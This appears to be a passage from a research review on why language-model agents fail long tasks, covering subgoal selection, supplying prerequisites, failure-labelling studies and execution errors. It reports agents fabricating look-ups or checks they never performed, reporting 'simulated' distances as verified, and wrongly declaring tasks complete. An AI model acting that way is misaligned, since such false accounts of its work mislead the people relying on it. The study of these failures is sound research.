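where $p(s_0,g)$ is how often that journey comes up. The best set of subgoals keeps both the routes and the planning short across all the journeys the solver expects to make.

A subgoal's value depends on how the solver searches. On a simple grid, a subgoal halfway to the goal helped two systematic search methods but slowed a random walk, because a random walker often reaches the goal without passing through the halfway point.

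### What people chose

To test the theory, Correa and colleagues made 30 maps of eight places each and had each participant learn one map by making 30 journeys on it. They arranged the places in random order around a circle so that distance on the screen gave no help. They then asked participants to choose a place they would visit on the way from one location to another. Of the 952 people who finished, the analysis included the 806 who had learned to travel efficiently.

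The theory predicted the choices better than two rival accounts that explain subgoals by the structure of the map or the regularities in good routes. An even better predictor was a simpler rule that chooses the place on the largest share of shortest routes, across all pairs of start and goal. This rule makes D easily the best subgoal in the small map. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut, since working out the full value of every possible subgoal would take more effort than it saved.

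People who chose a subgoal more often had also taken shorter routes, although the correlation was modest (0.29). People reported their choices after the journeys, and the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help, so these reports are better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they set any.

Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, also take into account the effort of planning the next part. Their participants built virtual block towers and couldn't move a block after placing it. In the first study, people had unlimited time to plan one section of a tower but only four seconds to place each block. They planned for about nine seconds on average. When two sections were the same size, people took longer to plan the one that was harder for a search program 66% of the time.

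In later studies, people who could choose which section to build took these differences in effort into account. Their choices were also consistent with some attention to how hard the rest of the tower would then be. A solver who chooses this way may put off a necessary subgoal because it is hard to plan, if another seems to give the same progress for less work.

Both accounts describe a choice among subgoals that the solver can already see. Between journeys, Correa and colleagues showed people every connection on the map, and the block builders could see the whole tower. Neither explains how a solver would think of a subgoal that it does not already see, as might be the case with the test database.

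### What supplying a subgoal should do

If an agent fails because it doesn't know a subgoal, supplying the subgoal should fix the failure. The gain should be largest on unfamiliar tasks, because the agent probably already knows the subgoals of familiar ones. Similarly, the labels helped students most when a procedure was new.

A gain alone doesn't prove the subgoal was missing, though. Software that divides a task into subgoals often removes old material from what the model has to read. It may also tell the agent whether it has finished each part, which helps even an agent that knew every part in advance. And writing out subgoals gives the model more room to reason before it acts.

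A careful test would start from failed runs in which the agent never acted on a necessary subgoal. It would repeat some with a reminder that names the subgoal, and others with an equally long reminder about a step the agent had already completed. If only the first reminder helped, the missing subgoal would be the likely cause of the failures. The studies below are less direct, but some of their comparisons separate these explanations.

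| Intervention | Model | Where the subgoals came from | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiAgent, five tasks | GPT-4 Turbo | The model | 21% | 42% |
| Subgoal checklist, web tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model, with examples | 23.0% | 32.1% |
| True recipes in place of learned ones, Minecraft | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The researchers | 54% | 79% |

### HiAgent and the flat tyre

In *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo wrote a subgoal before acting. Once the model judged that it had reached the subgoal, the software replaced the detailed record of the actions taken toward it with a summary. The model could retrieve the details later. The ordinary agent received one result after each action and kept the full history. Both agents had one worked example and at most 30 steps.

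The gains varied greatly between the five tasks. The success rate rose from 10% to 60% on changing a tyre, from 30% to 60% on stacking blocks and from 10% to 30% on mixing drinks. It stayed at 50% on carrying objects between rooms. On text adventure games, probably the least predictable of the five, it rose only from 5% to 10%.

The model wrote its own subgoals, so the method couldn't supply facts the model lacked. It could help only with subgoals the model could name but would otherwise have neglected or lost track of. This limit may explain the small gain on the adventure games, which otherwise seems to contradict the prediction about unfamiliar tasks.

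Hu and colleagues used the tyre task to find out which part of the method mattered.

| Version of the agent | Tyre tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No subgoals, full history | 10% |
| Subgoals, full history | 40% |
| Subgoals, only the last result kept for each finished one | 30% |
| Subgoals, with summaries and access to old details | 60% |

Writing subgoals alone raised success from 10% to 40%, even though the history became slightly longer, so a shorter history can't explain that part of the gain. Cutting the history didn't help by itself either, since keeping only the last result did slightly worse than keeping everything. The further improvement to 60% depended on good summaries, which also recorded whether the agent had achieved the subgoal. All the scores are multiples of ten, which suggests that there were few tasks, so the differences between the last three versions may come down to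 two or three tasks.

The long history did cause a different problem. In the block task, the ordinary agent could carry out fewer than 10% of the actions it attempted after step 20, compared with more than 80% for HiAgent. The ordinary agent attempted actions with unmet preconditions more often as its history grew, which suggests that it knew the rules but had trouble using what it had read.

### A checklist for web tasks

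*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team separate from the earlier Wang teams, tested a similar idea on 165 web tasks, such as finding a place on a map or managing a code project. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew up a checklist of subgoals for each task, with two examples for each type of website. At every step the agent checked which subgoals it had reached, whether it had finished the current one and what remained.

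The success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1% overall. It rose most on a site for managing code, from 30.0% to 50.0%. It fell from 31.6% to 26.3% on a discussion forum, which had only 19 tasks.

The checklist reduced the share of runs in which the agent got stuck partway, typically by repeating the same few actions, from 48% to 40%. But the share in which it stopped with a wrong answer rose slightly, from 9.5% to 12.0%. Neither type of failure necessarily means that the agent skipped a prerequisite. An agent may get stuck because it lacks one, or because it keeps clicking the wrong link to something it knows it needs.

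Wang and colleagues also used another agent's runs to check whether their subgoals were necessary. Runs that completed the entire checklist succeeded 79% of the time, but only about 60% of successful runs had completed every item. The rest reached the goal without at least one supposed subgoal, so many of the items were not landmarks. The checklist was still a useful measure of progress, because the share of items completed distinguished successful runs from failed ones much better than chance.

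The same team then used subgoals to train a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. During training, the model earned extra reward for progress towards subgoals as well as for finishing the task. It succeeded in 43.0% of the tasks, while a version trained without the extra reward levelled off at about 35%. Most of the improvement over the original model's 6.4% came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate successful runs.

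This is closer to subgoal learning in students, because the trained agent didn't need a checklist during the test. It got stuck in about 21% of its runs, down from about 33% after imitation alone. But about 31% of its runs now ended with a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the rewards, which train an agent to finish even when it isn't sure it has succeeded.

### Recipes in Minecraft

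The clearest evidence about missing prerequisites comes from Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and turn them into tools and other items. To make an iron nugget, for instance, a player first needs to smelt an iron ingot. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to list what each item requires. The model left out some requirements, added unnecessary ones and named items that don't exist.

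An agent that plans from such a list will skip any prerequisite the list leaves out. Lee and colleagues' agent, XENON, corrects the list from experience, although the game reports only whether each attempt succeeded. If all three kinds of action (mining, crafting and smelting) have failed repeatedly for an item, XENON treats the item's listed requirements as wrong. It then tries the requirements of similar items it has already obtained. Once an attempt succeeds, the materials used up show the true recipe.

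After 400 rounds of play, XENON succeeded in 54% of attempts at 67 goals. When it was given the true recipes from the start, it succeeded in 79%. The model and the rest of the software were the same, so a shorter history or an extra progress check can't explain the difference. The gain from the true recipes depended strongly on the type of item.

| Type of item | Success with learned recipes | Success with true recipes |
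|---|---|---|
| Wood | 85% | 95% |
| Iron | 46% | 83% |
| Gold | 74% | 73% |
| Armour | 28% | 61% |
| Redstone (a material for machines) | 0% | 75% |

XENON had learned none of the redstone recipes, because the program that moved the character couldn't gather the large quantities of materials that XENON requested as a last resort. Supplying the true recipes fixed this, and the same program then succeeded three times in four. The true recipes made no difference for gold, presumably because XENON had already learned enough.

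But having the right list doesn't guarantee an agent will use it. Lee and colleagues gave the true recipes to an older agent, Optimus-1, running on the same small model, and it succeeded in only 34% of attempts. It had to write a long plan all at once, and it sometimes chose wrong actions or left out items listed in its prompt. XENON instead prompts the model for one action at a time and reuses actions that have worked before.

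Detecting an unmet precondition may not be enough to rescue a failed subgoal. In tests with household robots, precondition checks flagged an unmet condition in 93% of the failed subgoals that reached the checks, but rescued only 14%.

Lee and colleagues' last experiment is relevant to the prediction about unfamiliar tasks. In a text-only version of Minecraft, where the character carries out every valid action perfectly, they changed some recipes so that the model's knowledge of the ordinary game became misleading. They measured the share of the 67 recipes that each version of the agent got exactly right.

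| How the agent corrected its recipes | Ordinary rules | Changed recipes |
|---|---|---|
| By XENON's method | 97% | 97% |
| By telling the model it had failed and asking again | 57% | 30% |
| Not at all | 53% | 13% |

XENON's method raised scores for knowing the recipes by 44 percentage points under the ordinary rules and by 84 when the recipes had changed, as the prediction would suggest. These scores don't measure goal completion, but an agent with a wrong recipe will usually fail to make the item. Asking the model again helped much less, because it often repeated its original answer. A small model may need the missing fact itself, whereas the larger models in the HiAgent and web studies improved when software had them write down subgoals they could already name.

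## How often agents' recorded failures are skipped prerequisites

Giving agents the true recipes turned many failed Minecraft attempts into successes, but that doesn't show how often agents fail in other work because a prerequisite is missing. Several teams have counted the causes of failure in records from agents that issue refunds, edit files, operate phones or control robot arms. None of them set out to count skipped prerequisites as strictly defined, so their categories have to be matched to that definition. The same records also help test the strongest rival explanation, that agents know the steps but fail when carrying them out.

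### How researchers label a failed run

Researchers record what an agent reads, writes and does, collect the runs that failed, and assign each one a cause from a list. People can label a few dozen long runs but not thousands, so for larger collections researchers often have a language model assign the labels and compare a sample of them with labels from human experts.

Two labellers can agree often by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

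$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. For example, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, had two people judge whether the evidence available before an action supported it. They agreed on 95.8% of 120 cases, with a kappa of 0.87, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68%.

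A high kappa means that two labellers apply the definitions in the same way, but both can still mistake a symptom for the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The waiting is a symptom of a mistake made much earlier. That mistake wasn't a skipped step, since the agent did try to ask.

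This Wang team, at Villanova University, is separate from the earlier ones. It had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to the earliest fault whose effects lasted until the end. The runs, in which several agents work together, came from two public collections. Half of the faults occurred within the first 18% of the run, and the typical gap between the fault and the final symptom was two thirds of the run's length.

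Human labellers had previously marked a decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. Claude's label was within one step of theirs in 59% of the 88. In 37, Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than they did, usually because the plan or the list of facts already contained a wrong assumption. Wang and colleagues did not have humans check Claude's labels, so some of these disagreements may be Claude's mistakes.

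Some failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collections, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs. This finding came from a text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

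### Planning errors and missing subgoals

HORIZON, the benchmark from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, covers far more runs than the Villanova study. Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. They lengthened short tasks in stages, and success fell steeply. In the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agent's success rate dropped from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest. A language model labelled the failures, and the most common label was "planning error", which includes skipped prerequisites.

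| Type of task | Failed runs | Share labelled "planning error" |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% |

Together, these shares imply that planning errors make up about 51% of all failures. Combining the shares for each model, 64.9% for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude, gives about 57%. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, but planning errors account for at least half of the failures by either calculation.

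That figure is not the share of skipped prerequisites, because planning errors include other kinds of mistakes. In one example from Wang and colleagues, which comes close to a skip, an agent looking for the answer with the most votes never changed the sorting from "New" to "Top". That step may have been useful rather than necessary, since the agent could also have read every answer. In another, an agent deleted a backup before it had finished moving the data, which is a step in the wrong order. In a third, a user asked for several statistics about high schools and the agent calculated only one, so it left out part of the request rather than a prerequisite.

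Requests of this kind become more common as HORIZON's tasks get longer, because one of its two ways of lengthening a task is to join independent short tasks. This adds results to deliver, but not necessarily prerequisites. The other way is to insert a necessary intermediate step, such as a permission check. Failures at these inserted steps would be better evidence on skipping, but the published labels don't separate them from other failures.

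The clearest skipped prerequisite among the sample runs is in a robot task, where the right arm grasps a cube, moves to a second cube and tries to grasp it without putting the first one down. But the model had to write the complete plan before the arm moved, so it couldn't learn from the failed grasp.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they report the shares of failures by domain and model, not by task length. Memory problems depended heavily on the model. Running out of memory accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's.

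The labels are moderately reliable. On a sample of 40 failed runs, kappa was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the labelling model and one of those experts. These figures measure agreement on the seven broad categories, so they don't measure whether the labellers could have told a skipped prerequisite from a misplaced one.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) use a narrower label in *DevicesWorld*. They tested five agents on tasks spread over phones, computers and smart-home devices. An agent might have to read an appointment on a phone, update a spreadsheet on a computer and schedule the heating. Four of the agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.7-Plus. The fifth, UFO³, also used GPT-5.5 and divided each task into subtasks for the different devices. No agent completed more than 12.5% of the tasks.

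Li and colleagues gave each failed run one main label, for the earliest major departure that led to the failure. They report the shares of each label separately for runs that reached the step or time limit and for runs in which the agent wrongly declared the task complete. The two sets combined give these shares of all failed runs.

| Main problem | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Reached the limit without getting needed information | 18.6% |
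| Reached the limit without completing an operation on the target device | 14.6% |
| Reached the limit without recovering from an explicit error | 8.5% |
| Declared success with a wrong output or device state | 26.3% |
| Declared success with conditions unmet on several devices | 15.0% |
| Declared success after omitting a subgoal, using the wrong device or location, or not confirming that a result was saved | 17.0% |

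The last row includes the label "omission of a required subgoal". UFO³ had the highest rate, at 20.4% of its wrong declarations of success. Such declarations make up 58.3% of all failures, so the label applies to at most about 12% of the five agents' combined failures. It applies to at least about 2%, because UFO³'s cases alone make up that share.

The label covers different things, so that range does not measure strict skipping. Most of its examples are missing results that the user asked for, such as a required text message that an agent never sends after finishing the main spreadsheet. The label would also be the same whether the agent never planned the message or planned it and then forgot. Forgetting is plausible because the four agents without a separate planner could see the text of only their ten most recent steps.

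Skipped prerequisites may also be recorded under other labels. For example, an agent that kept getting the same error because it hadn't set something up would count as failing to recover from an error.

The failures behind UFO³'s high rate are still informative. Its planner sometimes never created a subtask for a required result. In other runs, the planner treated a subtask as finished even though the agent had reported that it hadn't produced the result. As with HiAgent, writing down subgoals can't help when a required subgoal is missing from the list.

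### Acting before finding out

Many prerequisites consist of finding something out, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases, to test whether agents do this before they act. They used five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two different agent programs, and ran every case three times. A checking program compared the log of each run with a list of the facts the agent had to establish, so nobody had to judge the cause of a failure from a long transcript. People audited 300 of its decisions and disagreed with five.

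In 131 of the cases, the agent had to take exactly one action. In 37% to 67% of the runs where it acted, depending on the model and program, it did so before establishing all the required facts. When it established them all first, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and program.

These rates make it possible to work out how much of the failure comes from acting early.

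| Out of 100 single-action runs | Succeeded | Acted too early | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 53 | 46 | 1 |

Early action accounts for more than nine in ten failures in both rows. If every case of early action were a skipped prerequisite, skipping would explain nearly all the failures of two strong models from mid-2026.

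Most of agents' recorded failures probably aren't skipped prerequisites. For example, a refund tool works whether or not the agent has checked that the customer was charged twice. If the agent skips the check, the run counts as a failure even when the refund turns out to be correct. The check is a reasonable requirement, but it isn't a precondition in the planning sense, because the agent can issue the refund without it.

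An agent also fails the test if it misses any one of the required look-ups, and a single-action case requires between six and seven on average. An agent that fails may therefore have investigated the refund at some length and overlooked one record. Because the run ends after the action, nobody can tell whether the agent would have made the remaining checks afterwards.

A further experiment suggests that some agents looked for the evidence and acted without it. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and tested three of the agents, which still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record, although not necessarily before acting. An agent that made this call attempted the step rather than skipping it.

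Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined 142 failed runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, ignoring mistakes that the agent later corrected. Between 27% and 30% of the failures, depending on the model, were "exploration failures", in which the agent did not gather the information it needed.

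The label "exploration failure" doesn't distinguish agents that never looked from agents that looked and failed, but the detailed counts for GPT-4.1 help. Of its 53 failures, 16 were exploration failures. In three of these, the agent was wrong about its current position, typically which folder it was working in. Ten involved medical records, where a tool returned only part of a patient's history by default and agents often didn't realise there was more. The remaining three fell into neither group.

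Song and colleagues then changed the environment to show agents more of it, for instance by telling them how many records existed and how many they had received. All ten failures in the medical tasks disappeared, though four runs then hit their step or token limits. An agent that asks for a patient's records and mistakes a partial answer for a complete one knows it needs the records but falsely believes it has them all.

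The Villanova study found that agents also ignore information they already have. In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

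This high figure suggests that many failures involve an impasse that the agent could have noticed. In the bug-fix example, this would be a connection error in the test log that the agent reads and never mentions. The figure isn't evidence of skipping in particular, since an agent can ignore signs of any kind of error.

The most common origin of the failures was a wrong decision made with adequate information, at 42%. The second most common was fabrication, at 26%, in which an agent made up a fact, a look-up result or a check it hadn't performed. Fabricated look-ups are hard to classify under the strict definition. The agent has skipped the step, because it took no action aimed at it, but it usually knows that the task calls for a look-up.

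### What the labels can and cannot show

The table below shows where the studies' labels would fit under the distinctions used in the bug-fix example. "Part of" means the label also covers other kinds of failure.

| Study | Skipping | Wrong order | False belief | Forgetting | Execution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON | Part of "planning error" | Part of "planning error" | "False assumption" | "Catastrophic forgetting", "memory limitation" | Part of "planning error" |
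| DevicesWorld | Part of "omission of a required subgoal" | No label | Part of unconfirmed results | Part of "omission of a required subgoal" | Failed operations, most wrong outputs |
| SafeActBench | Part of early action | Part of early action | Part of early action | No label | Failure after gathering all evidence |
| Aegis | Part of "navigation failure" | No label | "State awareness failure", part of "navigation failure" | No label | "Tool output processing failure" |
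| Villanova study | Part of "decision" and "fabrication" | Part of "decision" | "Integration" (misread or dropped observations) | No label | Part of "decision" |

Each entry in the skipping column is only part of a label. Several other labels don't fit anywhere in the table. "Resource exhaustion" in Aegis describes how a run ended, and an agent can use up its steps for any of the reasons in the table. The DevicesWorld label for unmet conditions on several devices has the same problem. HORIZON's "history error accumulation" describes how an early error spreads, but not what the error was.

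For this reason, the data don't support an overall range for strict skipping. The 2% to 12% in DevicesWorld is for one mixed label, and the 51% to 57% in HORIZON is for a much broader one, so averaging them would give a number with no clear meaning. To get a usable estimate, someone would have to reread the failed runs, check whether the missing step was necessary, and look for signs in the agent's reasoning that it had considered the step.

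Even an exact count would depend on the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues made sure the instruction or the devices contained all the information an agent needed, and rejected tasks that were hard only because something was missing. This is sensible for a fair test, but tasks with obscure, unstated prerequisites may be more common in ordinary work than in such a benchmark.

### When the agent has the whole plan

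The DevicesWorld results support the rival explanation quite well, because many agents were working on the right step but did it badly. In about 60% of the failures, the main problem was missing information, an unfinished operation on the target device or a wrong output. Agents that lacked information had often opened the correct application but couldn't find the right page. Agents that didn't finish an operation were often stuck in a dialog box or a time picker.

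Song and colleagues found a similar failure in arithmetic. An agent collected all the handling times for a set of customer cases, then calculated the average incorrectly. When they gave the model only the list of times, it could consistently calculate the average. The model had the plan, the data and the ability, but all the other text it had to read apparently made it less accurate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed an experiment to isolate this kind of failure. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each five-letter word in it. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −7 and "river" is 30, the correct totals are 12, 5 and 35. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and its plan from the sequence of words.

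The models tested answered without writing out any reasoning, and all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge or planning from them.

Even a small, constant chance of error would eventually make a long running total wrong, but the models also became less accurate on individual turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors.

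Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The more errors the researchers inserted into the history, the lower accuracy fell. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others, which they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models are trained to predict what is likely to follow a given text, and a text full of errors probably continues with more.

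The effect did not shrink in larger models, but it disappeared in models that reason before answering. These models could also carry out far more steps in one turn. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not complete four.

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken execution errors for a failure to plan. They think the Apple puzzle study made this mistake, because the models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong. This explains the long Tower of Hanoi solutions well, but it is less convincing for the river crossing, where the answers were valid only up to about the fourth move.

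The experiment shows that execution errors are enough to make an agent fail a long task. It can't show how often an agent would find the plan without being given it, and an agent that carries out a given plan correctly may still leave out a prerequisite when it has to make its own. The running-total task also gives the model no prerequisite to skip, because it can look up any word at any time.

The two explanations can also apply to the same run. Suppose an agent never starts the test database, and its tests fail twenty times. Its history is now full of errors, which could lead a model prone to self-conditioning to make more mistakes in later edits. Someone labelling the run might then record a badly executed edit as the cause of the failure. None of the studies above tested this combination, but it is a reason to be careful about treating every execution error as evidence against skipping.

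The Minecraft experiment gives a rough idea of how the two causes can combine. Supplying the true recipes cut the small model's failure rate from 46% to 21%, so missing or wrong prerequisites accounted for a little more than half of its failures.

### Older models and newer ones

Most of those tested in these studies are well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 all came out in 2025, and the Villanova team worked from collections published that year. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in DevicesWorld, are more recent. The newest are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in SafeActBench, and both came out before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

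The results for reasoning models suggest that simple execution errors have become much less of an obstacle, but acting before gathering all the evidence was still common in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Skipping could therefore make up a larger share of the remaining failures, even if agents skip steps no more often than before. Song and colleagues saw the mix of failures change in this way on a small scale when they made it easier for agents to process tool outputs and follow rules in the airline and retail tasks. GPT-4.1's failures of those kinds fell from 14 to 6, but its failures to follow the user's instructions rose from none to five.

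## Why a model would leave out a step it could name

The HiAgent and web studies suggest that a model may neglect a subgoal it could name if asked. A question that circulated in early 2026 is a much smaller example of the same puzzle. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posted the question tried it on four chat assistants, and all four recommended walking.

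Working backwards from the goal finds the missing step at once, as in the derivation in *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026). The car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, and it is still with its owner, so any plan has to move it.

Models usually have the knowledge this requires. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that suggest a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. In cases where a model had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway, it could often state the relevant fact when asked about it without the task. This evidence is weakened by the fact that these models had already noticed the problem. The requests also have no solution, so there was no enabling subgoal to skip, and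 the researchers kept the requests that made a strong model fail.

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real prerequisites. The prompt described a grid of rooms, doors and keys in text and included every rule. When asked where a given sequence of actions would end, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 92% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 98%. The models then had to list the subgoals that would complete a mission, and a program carried out each list.

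When the program could add missing subgoals, the seven models' lists succeeded in 76% to 89% of missions. When it had to follow the lists as written, they succeeded in 36% to 72%, and in none of the missions that needed ten or more subgoals. The subgoals missing from the long lists were mostly opening doors and clearing blocked paths. In one mission, GPT-5.4 listed the red door named in the instruction but none of the other doors on the route. Scoring the lists as written is somewhat harsh, because the models also had to follow the program's conventions, such as dropping an object after picking it up.

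Researchers have proposed several explanations for such omissions, and each implies a different remedy.

### Steps that writers leave out

One explanation is the text that models learn from. Writers leave out what readers already know, so a model that learns procedures from their writing may leave the same gaps in its own.

Recipes have these gaps. An instruction to add spices and onions may not say what to add them to, and "mix" may come without any ingredients. In *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions* (2025), annotators filled in such details from earlier steps. For *PizzaCommonSense* (2024), researchers split pizza recipes into single actions and recorded each action's inputs and outputs. The language models they tested had difficulty supplying these inputs and outputs.

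Writers are more likely to mention a condition that readers might miss. For example, *Learning Action Conditions from Instructional Manuals for Instruction Understanding* (2022) includes a warning that a trimmer won't work correctly with the wrong line. The general tendency is called reporting bias, which *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) describes as texts rarely stating common facts and focusing on what is unusual. Reporting bias can mislead people too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate information in sighted people's speech.

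The first of two good objections to this explanation is that the bias seems to weaken in larger models. Earlier studies found that small models exaggerate it, but Liu and colleagues' results on the typical colours of objects suggest that very large models can partly overcome it. Colour is a simple test, though, and the results may not extend to knowing what a test suite needs.

The second objection is that a gap in knowledge can't explain why a model omits a step it can name, or the missing doors in Malek and colleagues' grid, since the prompt contained the rules. The explanation works better as a claim about writing habits than about knowledge. Someone giving directions to an office mentions the locked door but not the ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4's list looks much like such directions. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing how often models omit a step with how often texts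 mention it.

Supplying missing preconditions helps small models. In *CausGround* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 10.7% of simulated household tasks on its own and 36.0% when the software supplied the preconditions of actions. But supplying only the effects of actions raised success slightly more, to 38.7%, so the gain isn't specific to missing preconditions.

### Starting on the answer before the problem

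A model may also start working out an answer before it has established what the problem requires. The main evidence comes from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, by Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), a different Li team from the one behind *DevicesWorld*. The team collected 192,212 traces, or written records of reasoning, from 18 models working with text, sound or images. It also recorded 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud on 30 problems, which 15 of the models also solved.

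Li and colleagues listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science. GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared in a trace and scored its presence from 0 to 2. The elements include "selective attention" (picking out the relevant details), "forward chaining" (reasoning from known facts towards the goal) and "backward chaining" (working from the goal back to what it requires).

To find the order typical of successful traces, they measured how strongly each element $x$ goes with a correct answer $y$:

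$$NPMI(x,y) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

The result is 0 if the two occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they always occur together, and negative if they occur together less often than they would by chance.

Models most often started with forward chaining, in 45% of their traces on diagnosis problems and 36% on problems with a set procedure. The order most associated with success on both types began with selective attention. Li and colleagues compare this to research on physics problems, in which experts first identify the underlying principle and novices work from surface features. On simple story problems, however, the successful order began with forward chaining for both people and models.

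Backward chaining is the element closest to means-ends analysis, and it was rare in both models and people on the shared problems. Its average score, adjusted for length, was 0.52 in the models' correct traces and 0.26 in their incorrect ones. For people, the scores were closer, at 0.40 and 0.31.

People's correct traces also scored much higher for logical coherence than their incorrect ones (1.81 against 1.02), while the gap for models was only 0.18. People who were failing talked more about their own limits, whereas failing models checked individual steps 71% less than successful ones. When a model leaves out a prerequisite, its reasoning may therefore contain little sign, for a reader or for the model, that anything is wrong.

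These are correlations, and a hard problem could change both the order of reasoning and the answer. To test whether the order itself affects the answer, Li and colleagues turned the successful order for each type of problem into written instructions, which they placed before each problem. They tried this with 15 open models on 50 problems of each of 11 types.

| Group of models, by accuracy without guidance | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
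|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 points | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

Ill-structured problems, such as choosing between conflicting values, have no clear goals or known route to a solution. The strongest group of models gained 18.8 points on these dilemmas. This group is strong only in relative terms, since its largest model has 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues think weaker models lost accuracy overall because following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding.

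The grading may exaggerate the gain on ill-structured problems. When a problem had no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 compared the model's response with a reference response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. The guidance could therefore have made responses more like the reference without making them better. This concern applies less to the gains on well-structured problems. None of the problems required an agent to act, so the study supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for skipped steps in long tasks.

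### Rewards that count only finished tasks

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look Before You Leap* that rewarding only finished tasks teaches agents to act on what they already believe without looking around first.

The method they studied, GRPO, has a model make several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Leaving out a small constant, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the score

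$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt scores about 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. An attempt that found a necessary key but ran out of time scores the same as one that did nothing useful.

Ye and colleagues told agents to explore simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions they found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, but 18.8% after training only on finished tasks. The same training reduced another small model's share from 22.2% to 12.6%.

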